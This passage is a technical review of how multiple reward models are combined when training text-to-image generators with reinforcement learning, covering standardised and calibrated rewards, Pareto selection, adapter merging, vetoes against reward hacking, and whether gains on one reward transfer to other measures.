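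A weighted sum also lets a high score on one reward make up for a low score on another, at the same rate for every prompt. But someone who asks for a shop sign would probably give up more beauty for a better match to the prompt than someone who asks for a misty landscape.

### Putting rewards on one scale

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, standardise each reward before adding:

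$$z = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are that reward's mean and standard deviation over the current batch. GRPO's own division can't replace this step, because it rescales only the total. Suppose preference scores have a standard deviation of 2 and checklist scores one of 0.1. A picture that is one standard deviation above average on preference and one below on the checklist ends up 1.9 above the average total, so the checklist hardly counts. After standardising, the two cancel out.

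Ban and colleagues could then give every reward a weight of 1. But this assumes that one standard deviation of preference is worth as much as one standard deviation of faithfulness to the prompt, which is a judgement about value. Standardising can also magnify noise when nearly all pictures score the same, as GRPO did with the judges' nearly equal scores. Ban and colleagues calculate $\sigma$ over a batch of 48 prompts with 24 pictures each, so it is less likely to be very small than if they calculated it for a single prompt.

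Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, convert scores to win rates instead. For each prompt, the base model makes $N = 16$ pictures, and the calibrated reward of picture $i$ is its average predicted chance of beating the others:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. Every reward now lies between 0 and 1, which limits how much one overrated picture can gain, as Pref-GRPO's win rates do. A picture that scores 5 points above all the others gets a reward of 0.993, and one that scores 10 points above them gets hardly any more.

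### Pareto selection

Calibrated rewards still need weights if we add them up, and Lee and colleagues argue that the best weights may differ from prompt to prompt. They instead compare pictures on all the rewards at once. One picture dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The pictures that no other picture dominates form the Pareto set, also called the Pareto frontier.

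Suppose a generator makes three pictures for the prompt "a fox reading a map", with these invented scores:

| Picture | Beauty | Match to prompt | Sum | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lovely fox, map half hidden | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | No |
| 2. Less lovely fox, map barely visible | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | Yes, by picture 1 |
| 3. Plain fox, clearly reading a map | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | No |

If we keep two pictures, ranking by the sum selects 1 and 2, while Pareto selection keeps 1 and 3. A method that trains on the highest and lowest totals would push the model away from picture 3, the only one that clearly shows what the prompt describes. Tripling the weight on match would put picture 3 first, but the developer would have to know to do that for this prompt.

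Lee and colleagues use this idea to choose training pairs. They take a good picture from the Pareto set and a bad one from the corresponding lower frontier, then train the generator to favour the good one. How strongly they train it to do so depends on the difference between the two pictures' average calibrated rewards, so the method still partly relies on an equally weighted sum.

The experiments used MPS to measure general preference, VQAScore to measure how well an image matches its prompt, and VILA to predict how attractive people find the image. The alternatives were to choose pairs by the sum of the same calibrated rewards, or to train a separate model on each reward and merge the three models.

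| Method | SDXL: MPS | SDXL: VQAScore | SDXL: VILA | SD3 Medium: MPS | SD3 Medium: VQAScore | SD3 Medium: VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.30 | 0.826 | 5.95 | 13.39 | 0.908 | 5.79 |
| Sum | 11.62 | 0.834 | 6.26 | 13.56 | 0.912 | 5.83 |
| Merged models | 11.44 | 0.835 | 6.26 | 13.60 | 0.911 | 5.90 |
| Pareto selection | 11.66 | 0.839 | 6.34 | 13.58 | 0.914 | 5.94 |

Pareto selection did best in five of the six columns, but mostly by small margins, and the scores come from the rewards used in training. The comparison with single-reward training is more useful. When Lee and colleagues trained SDXL on VILA alone, its pictures beat the base model's 83.1% of the time on VILA but only 49.6% of the time on VQAScore. With all three rewards and Pareto selection, the figures were 79.2% and 54.6%. Compared with the VILA-only model, the joint model produced pictures that were slightly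 less beautiful but matched their prompts better. They matched slightly better even than those from a model trained on VQAScore alone (53.2%). On GenEval, which was not used in training, the joint model scored 0.59, compared with 0.55 for the base model.

Pareto selection is vulnerable to reward hacking because, barring ties, the picture with the highest score on any one reward is always in the Pareto set, even if that score is a mistake and its other scores are terrible. Adding rewards also enlarges the set, so selection rules out fewer pictures. If the rewards ranked 16 pictures independently, the set would contain an average of 3.4 pictures with two rewards and 6.5 with three.

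Ba and colleagues instead use the Pareto set as a target for each prompt. They argue that some prompts have a lower maximum score than others, and that pushing every prompt towards the same high target encourages shortcuts. In the loss they print, however, the shared target is a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient. A more convincing version of their argument is that a plain sum of rewards gives training no stopping point. To provide one, they make 50 pictures per prompt in advance, find the Pareto set, and train the generator to move the scores of dominated pictures towards it. They choose each picture's target using optimal transport, a technique for finding the best overall match between two sets of points.

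The system also drops rewards during training. GPT-4o inspects samples at intervals, and if it finds early signs of damage, the system removes the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. Training began with four rewards: CLIP and ICT, which score how well an image matches the prompt, and HPS and HP, which score preference. Only ICT and HP remained at the end.

Ba and colleagues counted the pictures that beat the base model's picture on all four rewards at once. The share was 17.1% for their method, 12.4–13.4% for weighted sums and about 11% for merged models. If the four comparisons were independent coin tosses, it would be about 6%. Training on HP alone gave 13.7%, higher than any weighted sum of four rewards. Removing bad rewards also seems to have mattered a great deal. With fixed targets, adding the inspection raised the share from 7.4% to 14.9%. Human raters preferred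 the full method's pictures to those from a weighted sum 80% of the time, but to those from HP alone only 61% of the time. These results support choosing rewards carefully more than they support using many of them.

### Mixing trained adapters

Developers can also train on each reward separately and combine the models afterwards. Clark and colleagues trained one set of low-rank matrices, called an adapter, on PickScore and another on HPSv2. They then used both at once:

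$$\theta = \theta_0 + a\,\Delta_{\text{PickScore}} + b\,\Delta_{\text{HPSv2}},$$

where $\theta_0$ is the base model's weights and each $\Delta$ is the change that one adapter makes. The pictures combined the two styles and were more saturated and detailed than the base model's. Changing $a$ and $b$ needs no further training, so a user could choose their own balance. The evidence here is a set of pictures, with no measurements.

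The general method is called rewarded soups, after a 2023 paper. It assumes that averaging two models' weights roughly averages their behaviour. A neural network's output isn't a linear function of its weights, so the assumption is most plausible when both models have stayed close to their shared base model. Lee and colleagues object that each model trains on a single reward with nothing to restrain it, and may over-optimise that reward before the models are merged. Merging did about as well as summing the rewards in their experiments, and slightly worse in Ba and colleagues' experiments.

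### Gates and vetoes

Ban and colleagues combined several of these methods to train FLUX.2-dev, a flow-matching model with 32 billion parameters. They trained their preference reward on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where people compare the output of different models. A judge model also scored each picture against two checklists, one of things the prompt asked for and one of things that shouldn't appear.

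The second checklist applied only to prompts that called for strict adherence. Adding flowers is a reasonable artistic choice in an Impressionist image of a country road but a fault in a minimalist image. Switching a reward on or off according to the prompt, which Ban and colleagues call gating, avoids applying the same trade-off between rewards to every prompt.

After a first round of training, they examined 205 failures and found two recurring tricks. The model was adding garbled text that nobody had requested, and it was making photorealistic pictures when the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. They wrote detector questions for both tricks and used the answers as a veto on the standardised preference reward $z$:

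$$\bar z = z - v \max(z, 0),$$

where $v$ is 1 if a detector finds a trick that matters for that prompt and 0 otherwise. A picture with garbled text gets no credit for being attractive, and a picture without it gets no bonus. If avoiding the tricks earned a bonus, the model could raise its reward just by satisfying the detectors.

Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each trained model's pictures with the base model's on 1,000 prompts.

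| Rewards | Win rate over the base model |
|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% |
| Checklist of requested content only | 36.6% |
| Both | 58.9% |
| Both, and the second checklist for every prompt | 60.5% |
| Both, and the second checklist for strict prompts | 64.2% |
| The same, with trick detectors as an added reward | 52.6% |
| The same, with trick detectors as a veto | 63.5% |
| Average of the 64.2% and 63.5% models' adapters | 66.0% |

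Preference and the first checklist did better together than either did alone, which directly supports combining rewards. But the way of combining them mattered just as much, since the same detectors gave 52.6% as an added reward and 63.5% as a veto. The veto didn't improve the overall win rate by itself, but it changed which prompts the model failed on. The model with the veto clearly lost to the base on 234 prompts and the model without it on 204, with only 92 prompts in common. That probably explains why averaging the two adapters helped. These tests don't isolate the effect of standardising the rewards.

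On Arena's leaderboard, where people vote without knowing which model made which picture, the final model scored 1,202 and the base model 1,133. On the usual Elo scale, that gap corresponds to the final model winning about 60% of direct comparisons. GPT-5.4, as a second judge, gave the final model a win rate of 57.2%. The researchers work for the company that runs the leaderboard and trained their reward model on its votes, so the reward and the test share a source. They also used a single random seed and chose each run's best checkpoint using the same 1,000 prompts on which they reported results.

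### Mixtures in released image generators

*Seedream 2.0* (2025) describes how ByteDance trained an earlier version of its image generator with three reward models, for match to the prompt, aesthetics and text rendering. A simple gate applied the text reward only to prompts tagged as involving text. After training the generator, the developers collected judgements of its new pictures, trained a reward model that took account of the generator's failures, and repeated the process. They used a fourth reward, for texture, to train a separate model that enlarges the pictures. The texture reward model had learned from sharp images and deliberately degraded copies of them.

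*MammothModa2* (2025) describes a weighted combination of reward models. One compares the words in the picture with the words requested, and another uses Qwen2.5-VL-32B to score how well the picture matches the prompt. *WeLM-Image* (2026) lists four separately trained vision-language rewards, for match to the prompt, aesthetics, text rendering and visual naturalness. The prompt-match reward combines a checklist made from each prompt with a judge that compares a picture with several others made for the same prompt. *WeLM-Image* also trains a faster model to predict this combined result from a single picture.

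All three reports separate text rendering from general quality. One reason may be that training can badly damage a generator's ability to draw text. Ban and colleagues found that this could happen with a second generator, Ideogram 4, so they added a text-reading reward.

### Shared blind spots

The main objection to combining rewards is that they may all miss the same faults. PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION aesthetic predictor all analyse images with CLIP networks, so the three rewards that Clark and colleagues summed were less varied than their names suggest. Seedream 2.0's three main reward models also share a CLIP architecture. If CLIP's output barely changes when a hand has a sixth finger, no weighting of these rewards will penalise the extra finger much.

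We can work out how much this matters in a simple case. Suppose every reward's error has variance $s^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The average of $K$ rewards then has an error variance of

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

Averaging three rewards cuts the error variance to a third if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 73% if the errors have a correlation of 0.6. At that correlation, adding more rewards can't bring it below 60%. Pareto selection doesn't solve this problem, because a picture that all the rewards score too highly can dominate better ones.

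One combination that Ban and colleagues tested failed. As a baseline, they trained FLUX.2-dev in five stages on PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP similarity, an object-detection reward and a text-reading reward. The trained model beat the base model only 29% of the time. Three of those rewards are CLIP networks, which fits the objection that combined rewards can share blind spots. But the scorers are also old compared with the generator, and the stages used different prompts, so the failure may have another cause.

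Proponents of combining rewards usually reply that developers should choose rewards that work in different ways and add new ones to cover what the others miss. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that aesthetic, preference and alignment rewards fail to detect structural faults in pictures, and that adding a reward that detects these faults reduces them. Ban and colleagues take the same approach with their vetoes.

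Rewards with different designs can still make the same mistakes. Ban and colleagues built their preference reward on Qwen3.6-27B and used the same model to mark the checklists and detect the tricks. When they replaced the preference reward with PickScore, which is based on CLIP, the final model's win rate was 62.6% according to Gemini and 62.3% according to GPT-5.4, so their recipe doesn't depend on that overlap. Rewards can also share a bias that comes from human raters, such as the preference for attractive faces that Mannering and colleagues found in several scorers. Adding those scores together would keep the bias.

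## Does a gain on one reward show up on other measures?

If a reward captures something people want, training on it should also raise other scores meant to capture the same thing. Clark and colleagues tested this by training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on PickScore and scoring its images with HPSv2, another preference reward. The test prompts came from HPSv2's benchmark and covered animation, concept art, paintings and photographs.

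| Training reward | Training prompts | HPSv2 score | Gain over the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 0.2695 | – |
| HPSv2 | HPSv2's | 0.3536 | 0.0841 |
| HPSv2 | Pick-a-Pic's | 0.3349 | 0.0654 |
| PickScore | HPSv2's | 0.2870 | 0.0175 |

Training on PickScore gave about a fifth as much gain as training on HPSv2. Changing the prompts mattered much less, since a model trained on HPSv2 with Pick-a-Pic prompts kept 78% of the gain. Most of the improvement therefore seems specific to the scorer.

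A fifth is still substantial. Training on PickScore lifted Stable Diffusion 1.4 above Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, the best untrained generator in the comparison, which scored 0.2786. The score of 0.3536 is harder to interpret because the gain behind it is about nine times the gap between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Dreamlike Photoreal, and HPSv2 was trained on choices between images from ordinary generators. Part of that gain may come from exploiting HPSv2. If so, a fifth understates the agreement between the two rewards on real improvements.

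The model trained on PickScore made its largest gain on photographs, where the model trained on HPSv2 made its smallest. This fits the less photorealistic style that HPSv2 encouraged in the matched pictures.

### Eight measures and four rewards

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues tracked many more measures. They trained four copies of Janus-Pro, a DeepSeek model that makes an image one token at a time, much as a language model writes text. The first copy used HPS as its reward, and the second used Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text queries. The third used ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and the fourth used HPS and Grounding DINO together.

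During training they tracked those three rewards and five other measures: the aesthetic score, PickScore, DeQA, VQAScore and UnifiedReward. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, but the curves for HPS stop at 1,200 because the scores began to collapse soon afterwards. The table is for the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro.

| Training reward | Clear rises | Clear falls | Look of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
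| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Grounding DINO, ORM | Vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colour |
| Grounding DINO | Grounding DINO | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both rewards, by moderate amounts | – | Still oversaturated |

PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. Results were similar for the 7-billion-parameter version. Training it on Grounding DINO also raised ORM, which makes sense because both depend on recognisable objects.

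Hong and colleagues concluded that each model was "optimizing narrowly for the specific reward signals" and called this a direct sign of reward hacking, but the curves alone don't establish that. Objects are easier to detect in a simple scene, so the detector reward encourages simple scenes, while the LAION predictor gives low scores to plain photographs of objects. A clear, accurate picture of a handbag next to a toaster could therefore get a lower aesthetic score without being a worse answer to the prompt.

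The images are stronger evidence. Under all four rewards, Hong and colleagues found bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. These are errors regardless of which colours a viewer prefers.

### Distorted images that score well

To find out why training hadn't removed these faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but people had judged one visibly distorted and the other not. A reward got one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

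| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Distorted image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
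| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPS did about as well as guessing. The aesthetic score did worse than guessing, by slightly more than chance would explain, so it tended to score the distorted image higher in these pairs. DeQA's result is perhaps the most surprising, because its developers built it to rate image quality. It may be better at detecting blur or noise than errors such as an extra arm.

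Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. In the other 59, it scored the clean image higher 46 times. A bent racket is still recognisable as a racket, so distortion usually doesn't lower the detector's score. During training, these ties neither encourage nor discourage distortions. HPS almost always scores the two images differently, which gives the model a difference to learn from, but whether the clean image scores higher is close to random.

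One pair of images illustrates both problems. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS gave the clean image 0.227 and the distorted one 0.290. Grounding DINO gave both 0.9. ORM gave the clean image 0.60 and the distorted one a perfect 1.0. A model trained on any weighted sum of these three scores would learn to produce images like the distorted one.

Hong and colleagues then built ArtifactReward to detect such faults. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts. As with VQAScore, the reward is a probability, in this case that of "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

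$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}.$$

The model's weights stay fixed, and only the wording of the question changes. An automatic procedure starts with one simple question, finds labelled images that the model gets wrong when given that question, and uses those errors to suggest new wordings. It keeps the wordings that lead the model to give the correct labels the highest probability, then repeats the process. One question produced this way includes instructions to look for odd lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic effects. The procedure needed only about 200 labelled images.

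The accuracy of 0.80 may be a little too high, because the paper doesn't state that the 202 pairs were separate from the images used to choose the wording. The more useful test is whether adding ArtifactReward improves a generator.

### The trained models under other judges

Hong and colleagues tested their generators on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require knowledge of the world. The prompt "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", for example, should produce a picture of mooncakes. GPT-4o rates each picture for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality.

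| Training reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

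The results for the smaller model don't fit the paper's conclusion that training brought narrow gains specific to each reward. Every trained 1B model beat the base model on all three scores. Training on Grounding DINO lowered the model's aesthetic score, but GPT-4o rated its pictures as more attractive than the base model's. Training on HPS lowered both prompt-match rewards, but GPT-4o found that the model's pictures matched their prompts better than the base model's did.

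The differences could come from GPT-4o's biases or from the prompts, since the training prompts and the WISE prompts test different skills. The choice of checkpoint may also matter, especially for HPS, whose scores collapsed later in training. The paper doesn't say which checkpoint it tested.

The 7B results support the paper's conclusion much better, at least for HPS. Training on HPS raised aesthetics from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency from 0.434 to 0.416. The model also scored below its base on both image quality and match to the prompt in a second benchmark, LMM4LMM, which uses two other fine-tuned judges. Training on Grounding DINO slightly raised the 7B model's consistency and lowered its realism. But ORM and the combined reward still improved all three WISE scores.

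Adding ArtifactReward raised realism on WISE by 0.05 to 0.19 in all ten comparisons, which covered both model sizes with the four rewards above and an existing mixture of rewards called T2I-R1. Consistency rose in nine of the ten, but aesthetics fell by 0.05 to 0.09 whenever HPS was one of the rewards. Hong and colleagues attribute this fall to less saturated colour. That is plausible, and it would mean that some of the aesthetic gain from HPS came from saturated colour, which ArtifactReward penalises.

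EvalAlign, a third benchmark, tests whether the objects and people in a picture look as they should. On the 1B model, the original rewards barely changed this score, which went from 0.764 to between 0.756 and 0.784. With ArtifactReward it was between 0.876 and 0.930. (The printed 7B scores for Grounding DINO and for the combined reward are identical to four decimal places, both with and without ArtifactReward, so one pair may be a copying error.)

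On the 1B model, the original rewards improved the pictures in several ways but did little about malformed objects, so it is only partly fair to call their effect "narrow."

### Weak and strong starting models

The contrast between the two sizes of Janus-Pro suggests a reward's side effects depend on how good the generator already is. Three other papers report enough held-out measures to examine this. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained two generators of very different quality on HPS. *ROCM* (Shekhar and Zhang, 2025) trained one generator on four rewards in turn. *Do Less, Achieve More* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared training algorithms using PickScore and the aesthetic score.

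Each cell below gives a score before and after training. The papers use different prompts and scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a cell.

| Experiment | Reward | PickScore | HPS | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HPS | 0.202 → 0.217 | Used in training | – | 0.363 → 0.380 | – |
| Xue and colleagues, FLUX.1-dev | HPS | 0.224 → 0.230 | Used in training | – | 0.405 → 0.376 | – |
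| Shekhar and Zhang, 8-step model | HPS | 21.18 → 21.69 | Used in training | 6.01 → 6.39 | 0.254 → 0.263 | 0.02 → 0.65 |
| Shekhar and Zhang, 8-step model | PickScore | Used in training | 0.261 → 0.279 | 6.01 → 6.30 | 0.254 → 0.268 | 0.02 → 0.49 |
| Shekhar and Zhang, 8-step model | Aesthetic score | 21.18 → 21.63 | 0.261 → 0.286 | Used in training | 0.254 → 0.266 | 0.02 → 0.52 |
| Shekhar and Zhang, 8-step model | CLIP score | 21.18 → 21.42 | 0.261 → 0.279 | 6.01 → 6.23 | Used in training | 0.02 → 0.33 |
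| Shekhar and Zhang, 20-step model, DDPO | HPS | 21.59 → 21.18 | Used in training | 6.25 → 6.01 | 0.266 → 0.263 | 0.33 → 0.50 |
| Yan and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5, DDPO | PickScore | Used in training | 0.262 → 0.212 | 5.41 → 5.70 | 0.243 → 0.242 | 0.18 → 0.20 |

Xue and colleagues' results are the clearest. Training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPS improved every measure they report, including the score on GenEval, a test of object accuracy, which rose from 0.42 to 0.52. Training FLUX.1-dev, a much stronger generator, on the same reward lowered the GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.56 and lowered the CLIP score. The FLUX pictures looked unnatural, or "oily". Training FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 also lowered the GenEval score in the Pref-GRPO experiments, so the drop is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

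A plausible explanation is that a weak generator makes many errors that lower its HPS score, and correcting them improves the picture on almost any measure. A strong generator makes fewer of these errors, so more of the possible gain in HPS comes from producing the colours and finish that it scores highly. HPS may also be less reliable on images from a generator newer than those in its training data. But the two generators differ in design as well as quality, so Xue and colleagues' comparison can't establish the cause.

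Training FLUX on HPS alone had lowered its GenEval score, but adding the CLIP score as a second reward raised it to 0.69, above the base model's score. PickScore stayed almost as high as with HPS alone, while the HPS gain shrank by a little over two fifths. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, where HPS alone had not caused a similar drop, the second reward left GenEval almost unchanged.

Shekhar and Zhang's results also depend on the starting point. Their 8-step generator is a consistency model, which learns to turn noise into a finished image in a few steps. It was a faster version of Dreamshaper 7, itself a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, and had lost some quality in the speedup. With a KL penalty, training on any of the four rewards raised every other score in the table. Even training on the aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt, raised the CLIP score.

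Much of this apparent transfer may be the recovery of quality lost in making the generator faster. The untrained 20-step version of Dreamshaper already had a CLIP score of 0.266 and a PickScore of 21.59, close to what the 8-step model reached after training. Any reward that favors sharper, more coherent pictures could encourage this recovery, whether or not it takes the prompt into account. The ImageReward score is an exception, since all four trained models at least matched the 20-step model's 0.33 and three clearly exceeded it.

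When Shekhar and Zhang instead trained the stronger 20-step version on HPS, using DDPO, three of the four held-out scores in the table fell. They also changed the algorithm, so the generator's higher starting quality may not be the only reason.

### One reward with several algorithms

The training method can change the side effects even when the reward and the generator stay the same. When Shekhar and Zhang's 8-step model was trained on HPS without the penalty, its CLIP score was lower than the base model's (0.247 compared with 0.254), but its aesthetic score was even higher than with the penalty. Training on the CLIP score without a penalty lowered both PickScore and HPS. A claim such as "HPS training improves prompt match" is therefore incomplete without a description of the training method.

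Yan and colleagues also compared rewards using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the simple animal prompts. They trained one set of models until PickScore reached 22 and another until the aesthetic score reached 7, then evaluated both sets in the same way. They measured diversity with LPIPS, which is higher when images look more different from each other.

| Algorithm | ImageReward after PickScore training | ImageReward after aesthetic training | Diversity after PickScore training | Diversity after aesthetic training |
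|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.624 | 0.581 |
| DPOK | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.639 | 0.623 |
| D3PO | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.599 | 0.620 |
| TDPO | 0.16 | −0.47 | 0.529 | 0.412 |
| DDPO with AdaScope | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.679 | 0.672 |

With three of the four standard algorithms, PickScore gave better results than the aesthetic score on both measures. We might expect PickScore to do better on ImageReward, since both are preference rewards. But with the fourth algorithm, D3PO, the aesthetic score gave better results, and the choice of algorithm made a larger difference than the choice of reward. AdaScope, Yan and colleagues' own method, applies DDPO only to a middle range of denoising steps. With AdaScope, the two rewards did almost equally well.

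Stopping training at a fixed score is better than comparing models after arbitrary amounts of training, but it doesn't make the two rewards equivalent. A PickScore of 22 may be harder or easier to reach than an aesthetic score of 7. DDPO took similar amounts of time to reach the two targets (13.2 and 12.3 hours), which is some evidence that they were similarly hard for that method. D3PO took about four hours longer to reach the aesthetic target than the PickScore target.

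Yan and colleagues also trained models on PickScore with the more varied Pick-a-Pic prompts. DDPO raised PickScore by 1.3 points but lowered HPS from 0.262 to 0.212, while TDPO raised PickScore by 2.5 points and HPS to 0.273. If these figures are right, training on the same reward can raise or lower another preference score, and here HPS rose in the model with the larger PickScore gain.

The 0.212 seems suspiciously low, though. GLIDE, one of the earliest text-to-image diffusion models, scored 0.236 in Clark and colleagues' comparison, and DDPO's pictures improved slightly on both ImageReward and the aesthetic score. The prompts differ, so this doesn't prove a misprint, but that one number is weak evidence.

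The algorithm can also affect the style of the pictures. When Shekhar and Zhang trained on the aesthetic score with several penalty formulas, each formula led to a distinct style, and all of the styles scored highly.

### Shared encoders

PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score all rely on CLIP, so they may share errors. The CLIP score can be just as similar to the preference rewards. In *ReNO* (2024), for example, it used the same CLIP architecture as PickScore and HPSv2. Training a model on one of these scores could therefore raise another because of a shared error, even if the images are no better.

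ImageReward offers a partial check because it uses BLIP instead of CLIP. If shared CLIP errors explained most of the agreement, training on a CLIP-based reward should raise the other CLIP-based scores much more than it raises ImageReward. In Shekhar and Zhang's experiments, ImageReward rose more, at least by a rough measure that divides each score's gain by the gap between the untrained 8-step and 20-step models on that score. Training on HPS raised PickScore by 1.2 times this gap and ImageReward by 2.0 times. Training on PickScore raised HPS by 0.9 times the gap and ImageReward by 1.5 times.

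Two scores can rise together without sharing CLIP, and sharing it does not guarantee that they will. HPS and PickScore both use CLIP and ImageReward does not, yet when Shekhar and Zhang trained the 20-step model on HPS with DDPO, PickScore fell and ImageReward rose. Hong and colleagues also saw no consistent rise in PickScore when they trained on HPS.

But ImageReward isn't fully independent of the others, because the people whose choices trained all three preference rewards may have shared a taste for vivid, detailed pictures. GenEval doesn't predict preference, which makes it a more independent test, and it's the measure that fell so clearly on FLUX. (It does use CLIP to identify colours.)

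The 202 pairs show that scorers of different kinds can miss the same fault. HPS and the aesthetic score, which both use CLIP, failed to favour the clean images, while ImageReward, which uses BLIP, did noticeably better. This is consistent with a blind spot in CLIP, but replacing the encoder wouldn't be enough, because MANIQA, which isn't based on CLIP, did worst of all. ArtifactReward did best, after its developers asked a general-purpose model directly about the fault and refined the question with examples of it.

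### Human ratings

All the held-out scores so far come from programs or models. In three of the papers, people also rated pictures from the trained generators, but none of these rating studies compared rewards.

Xue and colleagues showed artists pictures for 240 prompts, and the artists consistently preferred the ones FLUX made after reward training. This is evidence that reward training can improve pictures overall, even from a strong generator. We can't tell from this whether people would mind the loss of object accuracy measured with GenEval after training on HPS alone.

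Shekhar and Zhang asked ten people to judge 300 pairs of images. For each reward, the pairs compared their method with RLCM, which trains a consistency model with PPO, and both methods trained on the same reward. With most of the rewards, people preferred the new method's images for visual appeal but saw smaller gains in how well they matched the prompt. With the aesthetic score as the reward, the two methods were almost level on prompt match, as we would expect from a reward that doesn't depend on the prompt. Because the methods shared a reward, the result can't show how much that reward helped or harmed.

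In a study that also compared algorithms, Yan and colleagues had people and ChatGPT rate pictures on five qualities, including structure, fine detail and match to the prompt. Hong and colleagues used human judgement to label the distorted images but used models to rate their trained generators. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) reports, based on sample pictures from its own training method, that PickScore and HPSv2.1 gave comparable visual quality without reward hacking.

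A direct test would use the same algorithm to train separate copies of a strong generator, one each on HPS, PickScore and a detector, then ask people to choose between their pictures without knowing which copy made them. The raters would need to judge realism and match to the prompt separately. Otherwise, a more colourful picture could win even if it was missing an object the user asked for.

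## Does a more accurate reward model train a better generator?

Several research groups, working mostly with language models, have found that a reward model's accuracy only partly predicts how good the generator trained with it will be. Developers often choose between reward models by checking which one agrees with people most often, on the assumption that it will also train the best generator. They have some reason to assume this, because a reward that ranks two outputs wrongly pushes the generator towards the worse one.

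### What an accuracy score leaves out

Researchers measure a reward model's accuracy on pairs of outputs that people have already compared. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the preferred output the higher score.

A reward model's measured accuracy depends on which pairs it is tested on. Test pairs usually come from existing outputs by many models, but during training the reward model scores only the current generator's outputs, which become more unusual as training continues. A reward model can therefore do well on ordinary pairs and badly on the ones that matter later in training. For example, HPS did badly when it had to tell distorted images from clean ones.

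*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why collecting more data of the same kind may not help. A reward model usually can't reproduce people's judgements exactly, so training finds the version with the smallest average error on the outputs in its data, which the generator produced before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then changes the generator's outputs, and a different version of the reward model would have the smallest error on the new ones. Training on even unlimited comparisons of the old outputs wouldn't find that version.

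Their remedy is to retrain the reward model during training, giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the generator's current behaviour. The weight of a pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_1)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_2)},$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two outputs. If each output is now three times as likely as it was at the start, the comparison counts nine times as much. This needs no new human judgements, and Ackermann and colleagues report that it led to better summaries and chatbot answers than standard PPO training. It can't supply judgements about kinds of output that are missing from the data, though.

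Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores. A reward model that scores the better answer 0.01 higher is as accurate as one that scores it 0.90 higher, but the two gaps can have very different effects on training.

### Small gaps and weak gradients

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that a reward model must also separate the outputs that the generator is likely to produce. They measure this with the reward variance, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two outputs drawn from the generator for the same prompt:

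$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big].$$

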